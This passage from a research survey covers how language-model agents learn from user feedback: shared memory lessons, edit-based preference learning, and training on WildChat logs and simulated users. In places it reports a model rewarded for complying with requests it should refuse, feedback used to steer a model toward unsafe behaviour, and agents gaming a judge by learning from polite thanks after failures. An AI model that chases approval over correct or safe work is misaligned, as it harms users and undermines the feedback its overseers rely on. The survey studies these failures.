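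The researchers compared two kinds of feedback. With the simpler kind, the agent learns only whether it succeeded or failed. After a failure, it may record only what to avoid, because it still does not know the right action. The fuller kind adds a correction after each failure, which includes the complete sequence of right actions and how the agent's actions differed from it.

Each agent attempted all 97 tasks once in each of four rounds. The table gives the average success rate over the four rounds. In the last row, the agent used the other model's finished memory and could not add to it.

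| What the agent could use | Mistral Large (%) | Claude Sonnet 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy documents only | 6.4 | 24.8 |
| Documents and lessons from verdicts | 10.3 | – |
| Documents and lessons from corrections | 17.0 | 39.7 |
| Documents and the other model's lessons | 28.9 | 31.4 |

Mistral did better with Claude's lessons than with its own. One reason is that its own memory started empty, while Claude's was full from the first round. Claude had also solved many more of the tasks. Claude benefited from the weaker Mistral's lessons too, so each model could use rules that the other had written.

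The lessons helped mainly when the same task was repeated. By the end of the first round, the memory held lessons from most of the other tasks, but the agents did no better in that round than agents without a memory. Tablan and colleagues suggest this is because each task depends on its own rule. They argue that the memory does more than store answers, because the simulated customer behaves differently each time and the agent has to recognise the situation. Even so, the experiment shows only that agents improve on repeated tasks, and doesn't show that they can apply lessons from one kind of problem to another.

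Mistral often failed tasks even when it had the right lesson. By the fourth round, it had received the correct actions for all 97 tasks it had just failed, yet it solved only 23 of them. It also didn't reliably repeat its successes. When it solved a task using lessons from corrections, it had a 65% chance of solving it again in the next round. The chance was 88% with lessons from verdicts alone, though it had solved far fewer tasks that way.

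The researchers ran each version only once, and they work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they tested. The benchmark's feedback was also always correct. A bank's customers could perhaps provide the verdict by confirming that their problem was solved, but the full correction would have to come from an employee who knows the bank's procedures.

### Learning preferences from edits

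The right style for an email depends on who is sending it. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) proposed learning a user's style preferences from the edits they make to a draft before using it. Its framework, PRELUDE, measures the user's effort by edit distance, the smallest number of tokens that someone must insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into the final version. The aim is to keep the total over all drafts as low as possible.

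The CIPHER algorithm retrieves the preferences it inferred from the most similar earlier documents, combines them into one description and adds it to the prompt. If the user's edits then exceed a set amount, a language model writes a new description of the preference that would explain them. Otherwise, CIPHER keeps the description it used.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of a museum's web page. The draft reads "The museum opens at nine and closes at five", and the user changes it to two bullet points, "opens nine" and "closes five". If each word and each bullet counts as one token, the edit distance is 5, from two replacements and three deletions. CIPHER records that the user likes bullet points. Its next summary, about a library, has the bullets "opens at ten" and "closes at six". The user deletes "at" twice, so the distance is 2, and CIPHER adds that the user likes very short notes.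 If the third draft needs no changes, the total distance is 7. It would have been 15 if CIPHER had written full sentences every time.

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER in 200 rounds of summarising documents and 200 of writing emails, with GPT-4 as a simulated user. This user had a fixed preference for each type of document, such as bullet points for Wikipedia pages and simple, playful language for news articles. CIPHER had to infer these preferences without being given the document's type. Its total edit distance was lower than that of the methods they compared it with. Real people are less consistent, and they may edit a text to correct a fact instead of to express a preference.

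*Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) later questioned PRELUDE as a test, finding only a weak correlation between how well a system inferred the preferences and how well it wrote. It attributes this to the measures, simulated editing and preferences that PRELUDE uses. Its own method learns from samples of the user's writing, which could avoid the problem of interpreting edits. People make edits anyway, though, and *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) warns that making them write summaries from scratch would probably worsen their experience.

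*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) reports a test with real people that used choices instead of edits. Each of 28 volunteers made 15 choices between two responses, and the system estimated their preferences from these choices. The volunteers then compared personalised responses with GPT-4o's on 15 more prompts, without knowing that the purpose had changed. They preferred the personalised version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval: 57% to 77%). This is better evidence that a few reactions can reveal what a person wants, although the researchers supplied the prompts.

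### Context, memory and weights compared

The best place to keep a correction depends on how soon it has to take effect, who should benefit and how much harm it would do if it were wrong.

| | Context | Memory | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Can affect the next response | Can affect the next conversation | Takes effect after training and the release of a new checkpoint |
| Undoing a bad lesson | Start a new conversation | Edit or delete the entry | Restore an earlier checkpoint or train again |
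| Reach | This conversation | One user, or everyone who shares the memory | Everyone who uses the model |
| What the system may forget | The whole correction, when the conversation ends | Details that the note omits, or a note that the search misses | Unrelated skills |

Putting a correction in the model's context is faster than retraining on it, but it helps only if the model acts on the correction. Klissarov and colleagues used training to improve this ability, so earlier training can make live corrections more useful. Their method does not make the corrections themselves permanent, and they describe that as an unsolved problem.

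Sharing a memory spreads useful lessons, as the exchange between Mistral and Claude showed, but it can spread a bad rule just as easily. Tablan's system is designed to limit this by letting agents rate the lessons they retrieve. The ratings affect how prominently those lessons appear in later searches.

Changing the weights avoids the need to retrieve the right note, but it can damage other abilities. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained a model only on general requests, it became worse at maths. Tablan and colleagues add that every update needs computing equipment and a new round of safety tests. Retraining is therefore easier to justify for a mistake that affects thousands of users than for one person's taste in email greetings.

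A developer could also give each user a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, and leave the shared model unchanged. This would limit how many users a bad lesson affects. A later section covers simulations in which agents train adapters overnight. Gao and colleagues accept that adapters reduce the cost of training a model for each person, but note that an adapted model may no longer behave as it did in the developer's safety tests.

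## Studies that train on logs of real conversations

Most of the feedback in the experiments so far came from annotators, paid players or programs. Chatbot logs contain reactions from people who wanted the answers for themselves, and several research groups have trained models on these logs. These studies test users as a source of feedback, but they do not test live learning because the conversations ended long before the training.

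Most of this research uses WildChat, a dataset whose creators gave people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish their conversations without identifying details. The original version contains 1,039,785 conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, mainly with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 (Potts and Sudhof, *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, 2026). The requests are real, but people may avoid some subjects when they know that strangers will read their messages.

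### How often users give feedback

Estimates of how much feedback WildChat contains differ widely. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify the user messages in multi-turn conversations. It classed 26.51% of them as new attempts at the same task with feedback, 4.77% as repeated requests without feedback, and 1.25% as praise or satisfaction. The rest either opened a conversation or made a new request.

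In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used another model, gpt-oss-120b, to classify 10,000 follow-up messages. It labelled about 82% neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive.

The two teams calculate their percentages from different totals, and correcting for this widens the gap between their results. Jin and colleagues include opening messages, which cannot contain feedback. Without those, re-attempts with feedback make up about 36% of messages, twice the negative share that Peng and colleagues report.

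The gap exists mainly because the two teams count different things as feedback. Jin and colleagues ask GPT-4o how a message relates to the conversation's opening request, without showing it the chatbot's response. Peng and colleagues include the response and require strong, explicit evidence of the user's attitude. In one conversation, a user asks what it means to wear a hood in a fictional world, then how different social classes there interpret it. Jin and colleagues count the follow-up as feedback because it shows which perspective the user cares about. Under Peng and colleagues' rules, it would probably be neutral. Both methods should count a complaint that an essay is too short.

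Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, hand-labelled 109 conversations from WildChat and Chatbot Arena, the site where visitors compare models. They found feedback in more than half of the messages in later turns, the highest of the three estimates. Their definition includes rephrasing a request and asking for missing information, and many of the messages came from long conversations. Jin and colleagues also found that feedback becomes more common as a conversation continues, and that 83% of messages after the fifth turn were re-attempts with feedback.

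Feedback can be hard to detect automatically. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label whole conversations, it found only 36% of the feedback that people had identified, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback. Peng and colleagues checked 200 of gpt-oss-120b's labels by hand and judged its positive and negative labels highly accurate, but their stricter definition of feedback probably made the task easier.

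Many users do not react when an AI fails. Potts and Sudhof used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for failures in 100,000 English conversations from WildChat. It found failures in 63% of them, and in 79% of those cases the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. Most of the conversations contain only one user message, so some of this silence is unavoidable. Among longer conversations, the share was 50%. These figures depend on the model's inference about what each user wanted, and someone who leaves abruptly may have found the answer. Still, a system that learns only from complaints will miss many mistakes, especially errors stated confidently that the user believed.

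### Rewriting a response after a complaint

Jin and colleagues, who work at Meta and Johns Hopkins University, call their approach reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI). One version turns a user's follow-up into a preference pair:

1. GPT-4o identifies a follow-up that retries the task and contains feedback.
2. The model revises its previous response to take the follow-up into account.
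3. A reward model scores both responses, and the researchers discard the pair if the revision scores lower. Further filters remove pairs that probably came from unclear requests.
4. DPO trains the model to prefer the revision to the original, without the follow-up in its context.

The model therefore learns to give the revised kind of answer before anyone complains. To help it learn whose taste each revision reflects, the researchers add a persona to the context. A language model writes this persona from the user's past conversations, listing up to five points about how they like the assistant to respond. In a sample of 5,000 users, half preferred expansive answers and 36% preferred concise ones, so a single style would disappoint many of them.

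The other version of RLHI doesn't need a follow-up message from the user. The model writes 64 responses to a request, and a reward model scores them with the user's persona in its context. Online DPO then trains the model on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses.

Jin and colleagues started with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and included versions without the information from users. The table gives results from three tests. In UserEval, their own test, OpenAI's o3 model plays a WildChat user and compares each response with ChatGPT's original. The AlpacaEval win rate is length-controlled, meaning it corrects for the judge's tendency to prefer longer answers. Arena-Hard is a set of difficult requests.

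| Training | UserEval (%) | AlpacaEval (%) | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 32.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| Rewrites without the follow-up | 46.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Rewrites guided by the follow-up | 52.0 | 35.2 | 51.2 |
| Rewards without the persona | 47.9 | 77.0 | 64.4 |
| Rewards with the persona | 51.3 | 77.9 | 64.3 |

The most impressive result, a 77.9% win rate on AlpacaEval, is weak evidence of learning from users, because training with the same requests and no personas reached 77.0%. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from online training with a conventional reward model. This is unsurprising, because AlpacaEval has no particular user whose preferences a model could learn.

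UserEval provides better evidence. Rewriting without the follow-up raised the score by 13.8 points, and using the follow-up added another 5.7. Adding personas raised the reward-based version's score by 3.4 points. However, the test may favour RLHI because o3 also judges each response against a persona summarised from the user's history. In a separate test, ten people preferred the responses of the two RLHI models to those of the starting model 72.6% and 74.0% of the time. These people were not the original users, and they did not compare RLHI with the versions that lacked user information.

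Training on guided rewrites improved results by 23.4 points on UserEval and 17.7 on the standard tests with the filters, but by only 2.5 and 3.3 points without them. Data from 1,268 users worked better than the same amount from ten users. DPO worked better than training the model only to imitate the preferred responses.

The users never saw the responses in the training data, so their feedback may not apply to them. Jin and colleagues did not want to train Llama on ChatGPT's writing, so they kept the users' messages and had Llama write new responses to fit around them. For example, a user might have complained that ChatGPT's essay was too short, when Llama's essay is already long enough. The complaint would then lead to a pointless revision. The filters can remove such pairs only if the reward model scores the revision lower than the first essay.

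RLHI also improved reasoning, but the feedback was simulated. WildChat has no suitable conversations about complex reasoning, so Jin and colleagues took 10,000 incorrect solutions to maths problems from a dataset in which annotators had marked each step as right or wrong. A simulated user pointed to the first wrong step with a remark such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error." The model revised the solution, and Jin and colleagues then used DPO to train it on both versions. Its average accuracy on four tests of maths, science and general knowledge rose from 26.5% to 31.8%.

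The simulated users did not give the right answer, which makes them more realistic than the teachers in many experiments. But they always knew which step was wrong, because an annotator had found it, and a real user who could reliably find the wrong step might not need help. The experiment also had no control in which the model revised its solutions without the remarks, so some of the gain may have come from extra practice on maths problems.

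### Predicting whether a user was satisfied

Peng and colleagues used WildChat to train a reward model, WildReward, which can score responses to requests that no user has commented on. They had gpt-oss-120b sort users' follow-up messages into five levels: rejection, correction of an error, neutral, positive engagement and clear satisfaction. They removed the neutral cases, which left about 186,000 examples, and numbered the other levels from 1 to 4.

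WildReward learns to estimate three probabilities for each response: that the user's satisfaction y is above level 1, above level 2 and above level 3. Its score is:

R = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)

If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. In the Bradley-Terry model, only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same request is meaningful. WildReward's scores refer to levels of satisfaction, so a developer can also compare them across requests. This method makes more use of a conversation than single-button feedback like the "love" reactions described in a later section.

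However, some of the labels do not come from what users said. When a user's message is unclear, the labelling instructions allow gpt-oss-120b to label the response positive or negative based on its own judgement of quality. Peng and colleagues also changed 12,310 neutral labels to positive because the user had praised another response nearby on a similar topic. This increased the number of positive examples by 29%, which implies a new total of about 55,000, coincidentally also 29% of the dataset. Explicit praise made up only about 1% of their original sample, and complaints 17%. Many of the positive labels therefore probably reflect the labelling model's opinion or the team's assumptions about what users' silence meant.

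Another problem was that users often complain when a chatbot correctly declines a dangerous request, which can teach a model trained on their reactions to score refusals too low. The researchers used gpt-oss-120b to find and correct 572 such cases, about 0.3% of the data. On test questions where refusal was right, the 4-billion-parameter version of WildReward scored the refusal higher 90.4% of the time, compared with 28.5% without the corrections. But the corrections also made it score refusals too high on some harmless requests, where it favoured the helpful answer only 72.0% of the time, down from 97.0%.

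On standard tests, the 8-billion-parameter WildReward performed about as well as conventional reward models. It had the best score on a test of whether a model can ignore style and choose the factually correct response, with 69.7% compared with 62.8% for the best conventional model. On RewardBench, a widely used general test, WildReward scored 86.0%, while several conventional models scored more than 93%. As with RLHI, data from more users produced better results than the same amount of data from fewer users.

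Peng and colleagues then used the reward model to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO. The table gives Llama's average score on six tests, including maths, general knowledge and following instructions.

| Training | Reward model | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58.1 |
| Offline DPO | WildReward | 58.6 |
| Online DPO | ArmoRM (conventional) | 60.4 |
| Online DPO | WildReward | 62.6 |

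This experiment comes closer than the others to separating the source of feedback from the timing of training. With WildReward as the judge, online training on fresh responses gained 4.5 points, compared with 0.5 for training on stored ones. Online training with WildReward gained 2.2 points more than online training with ArmoRM, a reward model that learned from ordinary preference data. Using fresh responses therefore made a larger difference here than the source of the feedback.

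The comparison is not exact, because the online version chose from eight responses per request and the offline version from four. WildReward and ArmoRM also differ in their starting models and training methods, and ArmoRM is not the strongest conventional model in the team's tests. "Online" refers only to Llama's responses; WildReward itself never changed and received no new reactions from users.

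### Learning from hindsight

Both approaches reduce a user's message to a preferred response or a score. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) introduces self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), which needs neither a reward model nor a rewritten response. Like OpenClaw-RL, the framework from the opening section, SDPO compares the probability of each token in the original response with and without the user's feedback in the context, but it uses the whole message instead of a short hint.

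If x is the conversation so far, y_i is the token at position i in the response, and o is the user's next message, the learning signal for that token is:

A_i = log π(y_i | x, o, earlier tokens) − log π(y_i | x, earlier tokens)

A positive signal means that the token looks better in hindsight, so training makes it more probable. A negative signal makes it less probable.

In an example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet." and the user replies, "I said YES or NO only." The table uses invented probabilities and natural logarithms to show how the method would treat the model's answer.

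| Token | Probability before the complaint | Probability with the complaint | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| , | 0.40 | 0.02 | −3.00 |
| water | 0.70 | 0.60 | −0.15 |

Nearly all of the correction applies to the comma, where the model should have stopped. Little of it applies to the word "water", because some explanation is likely to follow the comma in either case.

When a follow-up is unrelated to the response, the signals should be close to zero. In one test, a user asked for an email to a colleague and then for the answer to 27 × 4. The second question barely changed the probabilities of the words in the email, so it would have had almost no effect on training.

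Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that, under idealised assumptions, the signal for a whole response equals the user's unstated reward minus a correction term. They describe this as implicitly maximising the reward. However, the correction term varies between responses, so the response with the strongest signal may not be the one the user values most. The argument helps explain why the method might work, but does not guarantee that it will.

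The main experiment used WildFeedback, which consists of about 3% of WildChat's conversations, selected to favour those with signs of feedback. The team trained four models on 14,000 of these conversations, which contain about 50,000 follow-ups. The table shows the scores of the two Qwen models before and after training. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning.

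| Test | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 37.9 → 46.1 | 49.3 → 51.9 |
| IFEval | 81.9 → 83.2 | 83.9 → 85.0 |
| Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 9.0 → 7.8 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 8.0 → 7.9 | 13.7 → 16.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 58.1 → 58.0 | 62.5 → 63.3 |

The smaller Qwen model improved most on AlpacaEval but became worse at the hard prompts, which are maths and coding tasks. This was the only clear loss. Two versions of Olmo 3, another open model, improved slightly on most tests. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that the method works best when a model can reliably interpret the user's message. This limits the method, because a model that misunderstands a complaint produces a misleading signal and has no outside judge to correct it.

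Training Qwen3-4B to imitate ChatGPT's logged responses lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, so SDPO's gains did not come from copying them. But the experiments did not replace the users' messages with a general instruction, such as a request to answer more directly. That comparison would show how much of the improvement came from what individual users had said.

### When feedback makes a model worse

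The most important evidence against training on these logs comes from Liu and colleagues, who conclude that feedback helps researchers understand users but is a noisy signal for training.

Praise was one source of noise, because users tended to praise a chatbot when it complied with a request it should have refused. Rewarding every response that users liked would therefore reinforce some harmful ones. Requests that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones and, in the Chatbot Arena data, also less specific and less demanding than average. Refusals made up less than 3% of responses in every group the researchers examined, so they did not explain the negative feedback.

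Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on complaints. They had GPT-4o-mini answer each request again twice, once from scratch and once given the original response and the user's complaint. A reward model then compared the new answers. Even when the reward model was given the complaint, it rated the answer that used the complaint higher only 48% of the time on the Chatbot Arena data and 44% on WildChat. When it wasn't given the complaint, the figures fell to 19% and 9%.

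The lower figures are partly due to the judge. Don-Yehiya and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, found that a model often fails to recognise a better answer unless it is told what the user objected to. But this cannot explain the results when the judge was shown the complaint. Those may have arisen because GPT-4o-mini wrote better answers from scratch than when it revised a weaker model's answers.

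The researchers also trained two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate the new answers. They tested the trained models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 longer and more complex requests from WildBench. The table shows the results for WildChat. WildBench scores can be negative.

| Training | MT-Bench: Vicuna | MT-Bench: Mistral | WildBench: Vicuna | WildBench: Mistral |
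|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random requests, answered from scratch | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Requests that led to complaints, answered from scratch | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same requests, answered using the complaints | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Of the three training methods, using the complaints gave the best results on MT-Bench and the worst on WildBench. With the Chatbot Arena data, it improved only Vicuna's score on MT-Bench and again reduced both models' WildBench scores. Each result is an average of five training runs, and the losses on WildBench relative to training on random requests were statistically significant. Training on requests that had led to complaints gave no better WildBench results than training on random ones, so complaints did not help to identify useful examples either.

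Liu and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that training on these answers encourages a model to guess what a user left unsaid. This may help with a short, vague question but interfere with a long request that already specifies what the user wants. If someone asks for a graph and then for a label on the vertical axis, a model can reasonably learn to label axes in future. But if someone asks for a 1,000-word report and later wants it in 300 words, a model that learns to start with 300 will write too little for the next person who asks for 1,000.

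### How far later methods solve the problem

Unfiltered feedback barely helped in RLHI, which fits what Liu and colleagues found about noise, but the results also show that filtering can prevent much of the harm. On AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, rewrites that used the follow-up scored only 0.5 and 1.2 points higher than rewrites that did not, so the users' messages added little to general performance. They helped more clearly on UserEval, which measures how well a response suits a particular person.

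Filtering also makes the method depend more on conventional preference training. RLHI uses a conventional reward model to select which of the users' corrections to keep, so users' feedback does not replace annotators' judgments. The filter may discard evidence of a user's unusual but reasonable preference.

To test how much the choice of conversations matters to SDPO, Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 conversations chosen at random from WildChat instead of the feedback-rich selection. The model gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval, compared with 2.6 for the feedback-rich selection, and scored 13.4 on hard prompts, below the starting model's 14.0. The random conversations did not cause a general decline, but the model did better on ordinary requests and slightly worse on difficult tasks, a pattern similar to Liu and colleagues' results.

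*DRIFT* (2025) builds DPO pairs in which the rejected half is a logged response that left a user dissatisfied and the preferred half is a fresh response from the current model. The method does not interpret the user's complaint in detail, which protects the model from copying a misguided correction. However, it assumes that the new response is better than the one the user disliked. This is reasonable when the logged response came from a much weaker chatbot, but less so when the current model would make the same mistake.

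Another approach separates the parts of a message that should affect training differently. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) divide each message into three types of content. A "fix" is something that any valid answer to the original request needed, such as a correct fact. A "spec" is an optional refinement, such as an analogy about kitchens. The third type is everything else, including unrelated requests (such as one for a poem) and wishes that conflict with the original request, and it has no effect on training.

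Their system then trains two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. One learns the fixes through a version of SDPO, with a penalty for changing the model's behaviour in other ways. The other takes the request and the first adapter's answer as input and determines whether an optional refinement would help. In the report example, the request for 300 words conflicts with the original request for 1,000, so neither adapter should learn from it.

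This addresses Liu and colleagues' explanation more directly than filtering by overall quality does. Li and colleagues report strong results on two benchmarks built from user feedback. The distinction may still be hard to draw in practice, because the original version of the model being trained judges what a valid answer required, and no stronger model checks its judgments.

The later work has not overturned the negative result on WildBench. Jin, Peng, Kleine Buening and their colleagues did not use that benchmark. *DRIFT* did, but it ignores what complaints say, so it cannot show whether their content helps. Liu and colleagues also trained older models to imitate a stronger model's answers, while the later studies mostly used newer models and trained them using comparisons or changes in probability. Any of these differences could explain the later studies' better results. A fair test would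 add RLHI's filters to Liu and colleagues' experiment.

### Old reactions to other models

None of these studies tested live learning, because no real user reacted to the model in training and then used an improved version of it. Peng et al. and Kleine Buening et al. used reactions to ChatGPT's answers. Jin et al. replaced those answers with Llama's, and Liu et al. trained on answers from GPT-4o-mini.

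Training on logs from older models could make user feedback look less useful than it is. Tang and colleagues found that stored responses help more when they resemble what the model being trained would write. A complaint about a mistake that GPT-3.5 made in 2023 may be of little use for training a newer model that no longer makes it. But old logs give researchers time to filter out abuse and misunderstandings, while a system that updated within minutes would have to filter them much faster. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that SDPO by itself cannot distinguish honest feedback from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

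Jin and colleagues believe that letting a deployed model keep learning from its own users would bring major gains over training on their fixed dataset, but they have not tested this. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested live updates with a simulated user. Qwen3-4B wrote summaries for a user who liked short, casual and simple text, and learned from the user's replies. After 50 exchanges, a language model judge preferred its summaries to the original model's more than 85% of the time. When the user's preferences reversed after 250 exchanges, Qwen3-4B soon adapted. However, the same language model simulated the user and judged the summaries, and each of the user's replies commented directly on the style it had been told to prefer.

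## Simulations of agents that learn from users over time

To study the long-term effects of constant learning, researchers need an agent that updates many times and users who react to each new version. Few researchers have a product that could provide both, so most use a language model to simulate the user. The agent does some work, updates its weights based on the simulated user's reactions, and then continues working. These reactions are to the learning agent's own work, unlike those in the logs discussed in the previous section, and researchers can often check whether they were justified.

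### Learning without stopping work

Wang and colleagues designed the OpenClaw-RL framework to train an agent while people are using it. A server runs the current policy and answers requests. The user's computer carries out the agent's actions and returns what happens next, such as the user's reply or a program's output. A judge model compares each action with what followed it, and a training process updates the weights. These four processes run in parallel, so a slow judgment doesn't delay the agent's next reply.

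The judge votes +1 on an action if a tool runs without errors or the user moves on, −1 if there is an error or the user asks for any change, and 0 if the reaction is ambiguous.

If the reaction contains a useful correction, the judge also writes several versions of the hint described in the opening section. OpenClaw-RL uses the version that least changes which tokens the model is most likely to produce. Training can become unstable if a hint steers the model towards text it would almost never write.

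The chosen hint then provides a target for each position in the response. OpenClaw-RL takes the four tokens that the model considered most likely there and gives each one a signal:

signal = w × clip( log p(token, with the hint) − log p(token, without it), −C, C )

Here w is the token's share of the four tokens' combined probability, and "clip" keeps the change between −C and C. In the tests with simulated users, C was 1. Suppose a user has asked for plain sentences, but the response opened with a bold heading. With invented probabilities, the signals for the first token would be:

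| Possible first token | Probability without the hint | Probability with the hint | Change in log probability | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker for bold text | 0.60 | 0.05 | −2.48, cut to −1 | −0.60 |
| The | 0.20 | 0.70 | +1.25, cut to +1 | +0.20 |
| Sara | 0.10 | 0.15 | +0.41 | +0.04 |
| First | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.69 | −0.07 |

Training makes the bold marker less likely and "The" more likely. The limit C stops a few extreme changes from dominating. In one test without C, responses grew steadily longer until half reached the maximum length, compared with a fifth when Wang and colleagues applied C.

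SDPO, the self-distillation method in the previous section, uses only the token the model wrote. When Wang and colleagues restricted OpenClaw-RL in the same way, it needed 31 sessions on average to learn what a simulated user wanted, compared with about 10 when it used four tokens. The other three tokens probably help because they indicate what to write instead.

### Three users with fixed tastes

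In these tests, the language model Qwen3-32B simulated all the users, who were working on school maths problems. A student disliked answers that looked machine-written, with bold text or numbered lists. A teaching assistant wanted grading comments of at least 100 tokens, and a teacher wanted warm phrases such as "well done!" Each user opened with a fixed request that did not mention the preference, then asked for changes if the response did not meet it. The agent, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, updated its weights after every 16 judged examples. Wang and colleagues counted a preference as learned once the agent's first response met it in three sessions in a row.

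The table shows the average number of sessions this took. Mem0 and Cognee are memory systems.

| Method | One model shared by all three users | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw-RL, votes and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Votes only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Votes and hints worked better together than apart, because most reactions yield a vote but few contain a correction. However, retraining beat memory only when the users shared a model. With separate models, the two approaches were equally fast on average, although the student's preference took 19.2 sessions to learn by retraining and 13.4 with Mem0. Wang and colleagues suspect that sharing helped because the three preferences are linked, but real users of one model may want opposite things.

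None of the three preferences concerns whether the maths is right, and a short program could check them all. Before training, the agent's comment on one correct solution only stated the answer. After training, it wrote several paragraphs of praise, some of it because the solution left out a step the problem did not require. The new comment met the simulated teacher's preference, but it is not obviously better teaching.

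Wang and colleagues also trained agents to work in a command line, operate a graphical interface, repair software and call tools. These tasks had no user, and the votes came from program output and changes on the screen. Adding votes on individual steps to the reward for the final result raised the tool-calling agent's score from 0.19 to 0.25 and the graphical agent's from 0.31 to 0.33. The graphical agent's test tasks came from its training set. These results support learning from consequences, as Silver and Sutton recommend, but they are not evidence about learning from users.

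### A year of nightly lessons

OpenClaw-RL's simulated users had at most 72 sessions each. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) followed agents for much longer, in 127 simulated "lives" of up to a year. It used two very small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion parameters, because models of this size can run on a phone or laptop without sending the user's reactions elsewhere. Everything the agent learned went into an adapter.

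Each simulated day has four steps:

1. The agent attempts 30 tasks, and a simulated user reacts to each attempt.
2. A judge decides which attempts were good enough to learn from.
3. Overnight, the adapter trains on these lessons and on other recent ones.
4. In the morning, the agent usually takes an exam on tasks that it never learns from.

Most lives took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to find and buy a product that fits a request. The shop scores each purchase from 0 to 1, and Kongsilp counts anything below 0.5 as a failure. The exam score is the average score over 50 requests, multiplied by 100. The untrained 0.6-billion-parameter model scored about 13.

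The first experiment compared different judges over 14 days, with five lives for each.

| Judge | How it chooses lessons | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | The shop's own score | 63.2 |
| Stated verdict | The user's reaction, read without error | 41.6 |
| Self-judgment | The agent reviews its own attempt | 27.0 |
| Self-judgment with the user's words | The agent reviews its attempt and the user's comment | 23.1 |
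| None | The agent never learns | 14.2 |

Agents that judged themselves improved almost as fast as those that learned from the true outcome, then lost most of what they had gained. On day 7, the self-judging agents averaged 55 without the user's words and 45 with them. Kongsilp let five self-judging agents that had the user's words continue for a year. Their average peaked at 52 around day 6, fell back to its starting level by day 14 and ended the year at 5. The one agent that learned from the true outcome for a year finished at 61. Three adapter designs meant to protect earlier learning did not prevent the decline.

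The stated verdict is an idealized signal that no real system has, because the judge never misreads the user. Even so, it provided at most seven lessons per life in two weeks, because the simulated user was often silent and praised only perfect purchases, which the untrained agent rarely made. Three of the five lives still reached scores of 54 to 61, while the other two stayed close to their starting scores.

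The agent needed so few lessons because it had little to learn. The untrained model bought something on only 19% of exam tasks, and on the rest it kept browsing until it ran out of steps. After two weeks of learning from the true outcome, it had learned to press the "Buy Now" button and bought something 99% of the time, but its purchases fitted the requests no better than before. The results may not carry over to work where the hard part is doing the task well.

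### When thanks pass for approval

Kongsilp next tried a separate judge, a small model that classifies the user's reaction as approval, disapproval or unclear. It is given the request and the reaction but not the agent's work. Its weights are fixed, so training the agent cannot make it more lenient. With a user who reacted plainly to each outcome, agents trained on this judge's choices averaged 39.7 after two weeks, compared with 16.1 for agents that judged themselves with the user's words. With five lives per method, the difference could be due to chance.

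Kongsilp also tested a more realistic user, who might complain politely, answer vaguely, or give up and thank the agent for trying. This test used a new version of the judge, trained on about 48,000 reactions that a larger model had labelled. Two of the five lives scored 55 and 57 on day 14. The other three fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered.

In one of those lives, a shopper asked for men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60. The agent bought nothing. The shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left, and the judge gave this reaction its top score with 92% confidence. The agent then learned from the attempt as an example of how to serve a customer. Each of the three agents learned from one to three such attempts on the first night, then stopped buying almost entirely. As a result, at least 96% of the attempts they learned from were failures.

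Kongsilp's next version of the judge first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result. Thanks for the effort doesn't count as one. If the verdict is clear, and only then, the judge classifies it as good or bad. On recorded reactions, this cut the share of polite complaints and resigned goodbyes that the judge classified as success from 15.8% to 1.0%, but it also cut the share of plain acceptances it recognised from 70% to 59%. The test somewhat overstates the new judge's accuracy, because the guide for labelling its training data included an example almost identical to the loafers shopper's goodbye.

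Four of the five agents trained with this judge scored 53 to 60 on day 14, close to the 63 scored by agents that learned from the true outcome. The fifth collapsed after learning from a single polite goodbye. When Kongsilp extended the experiment to 60 days, the other four agents' scores fell to between 36 and 44 by day 30 and between 9 and 22 by day 60. Agents that learned from the true outcome still averaged 62 on day 60.

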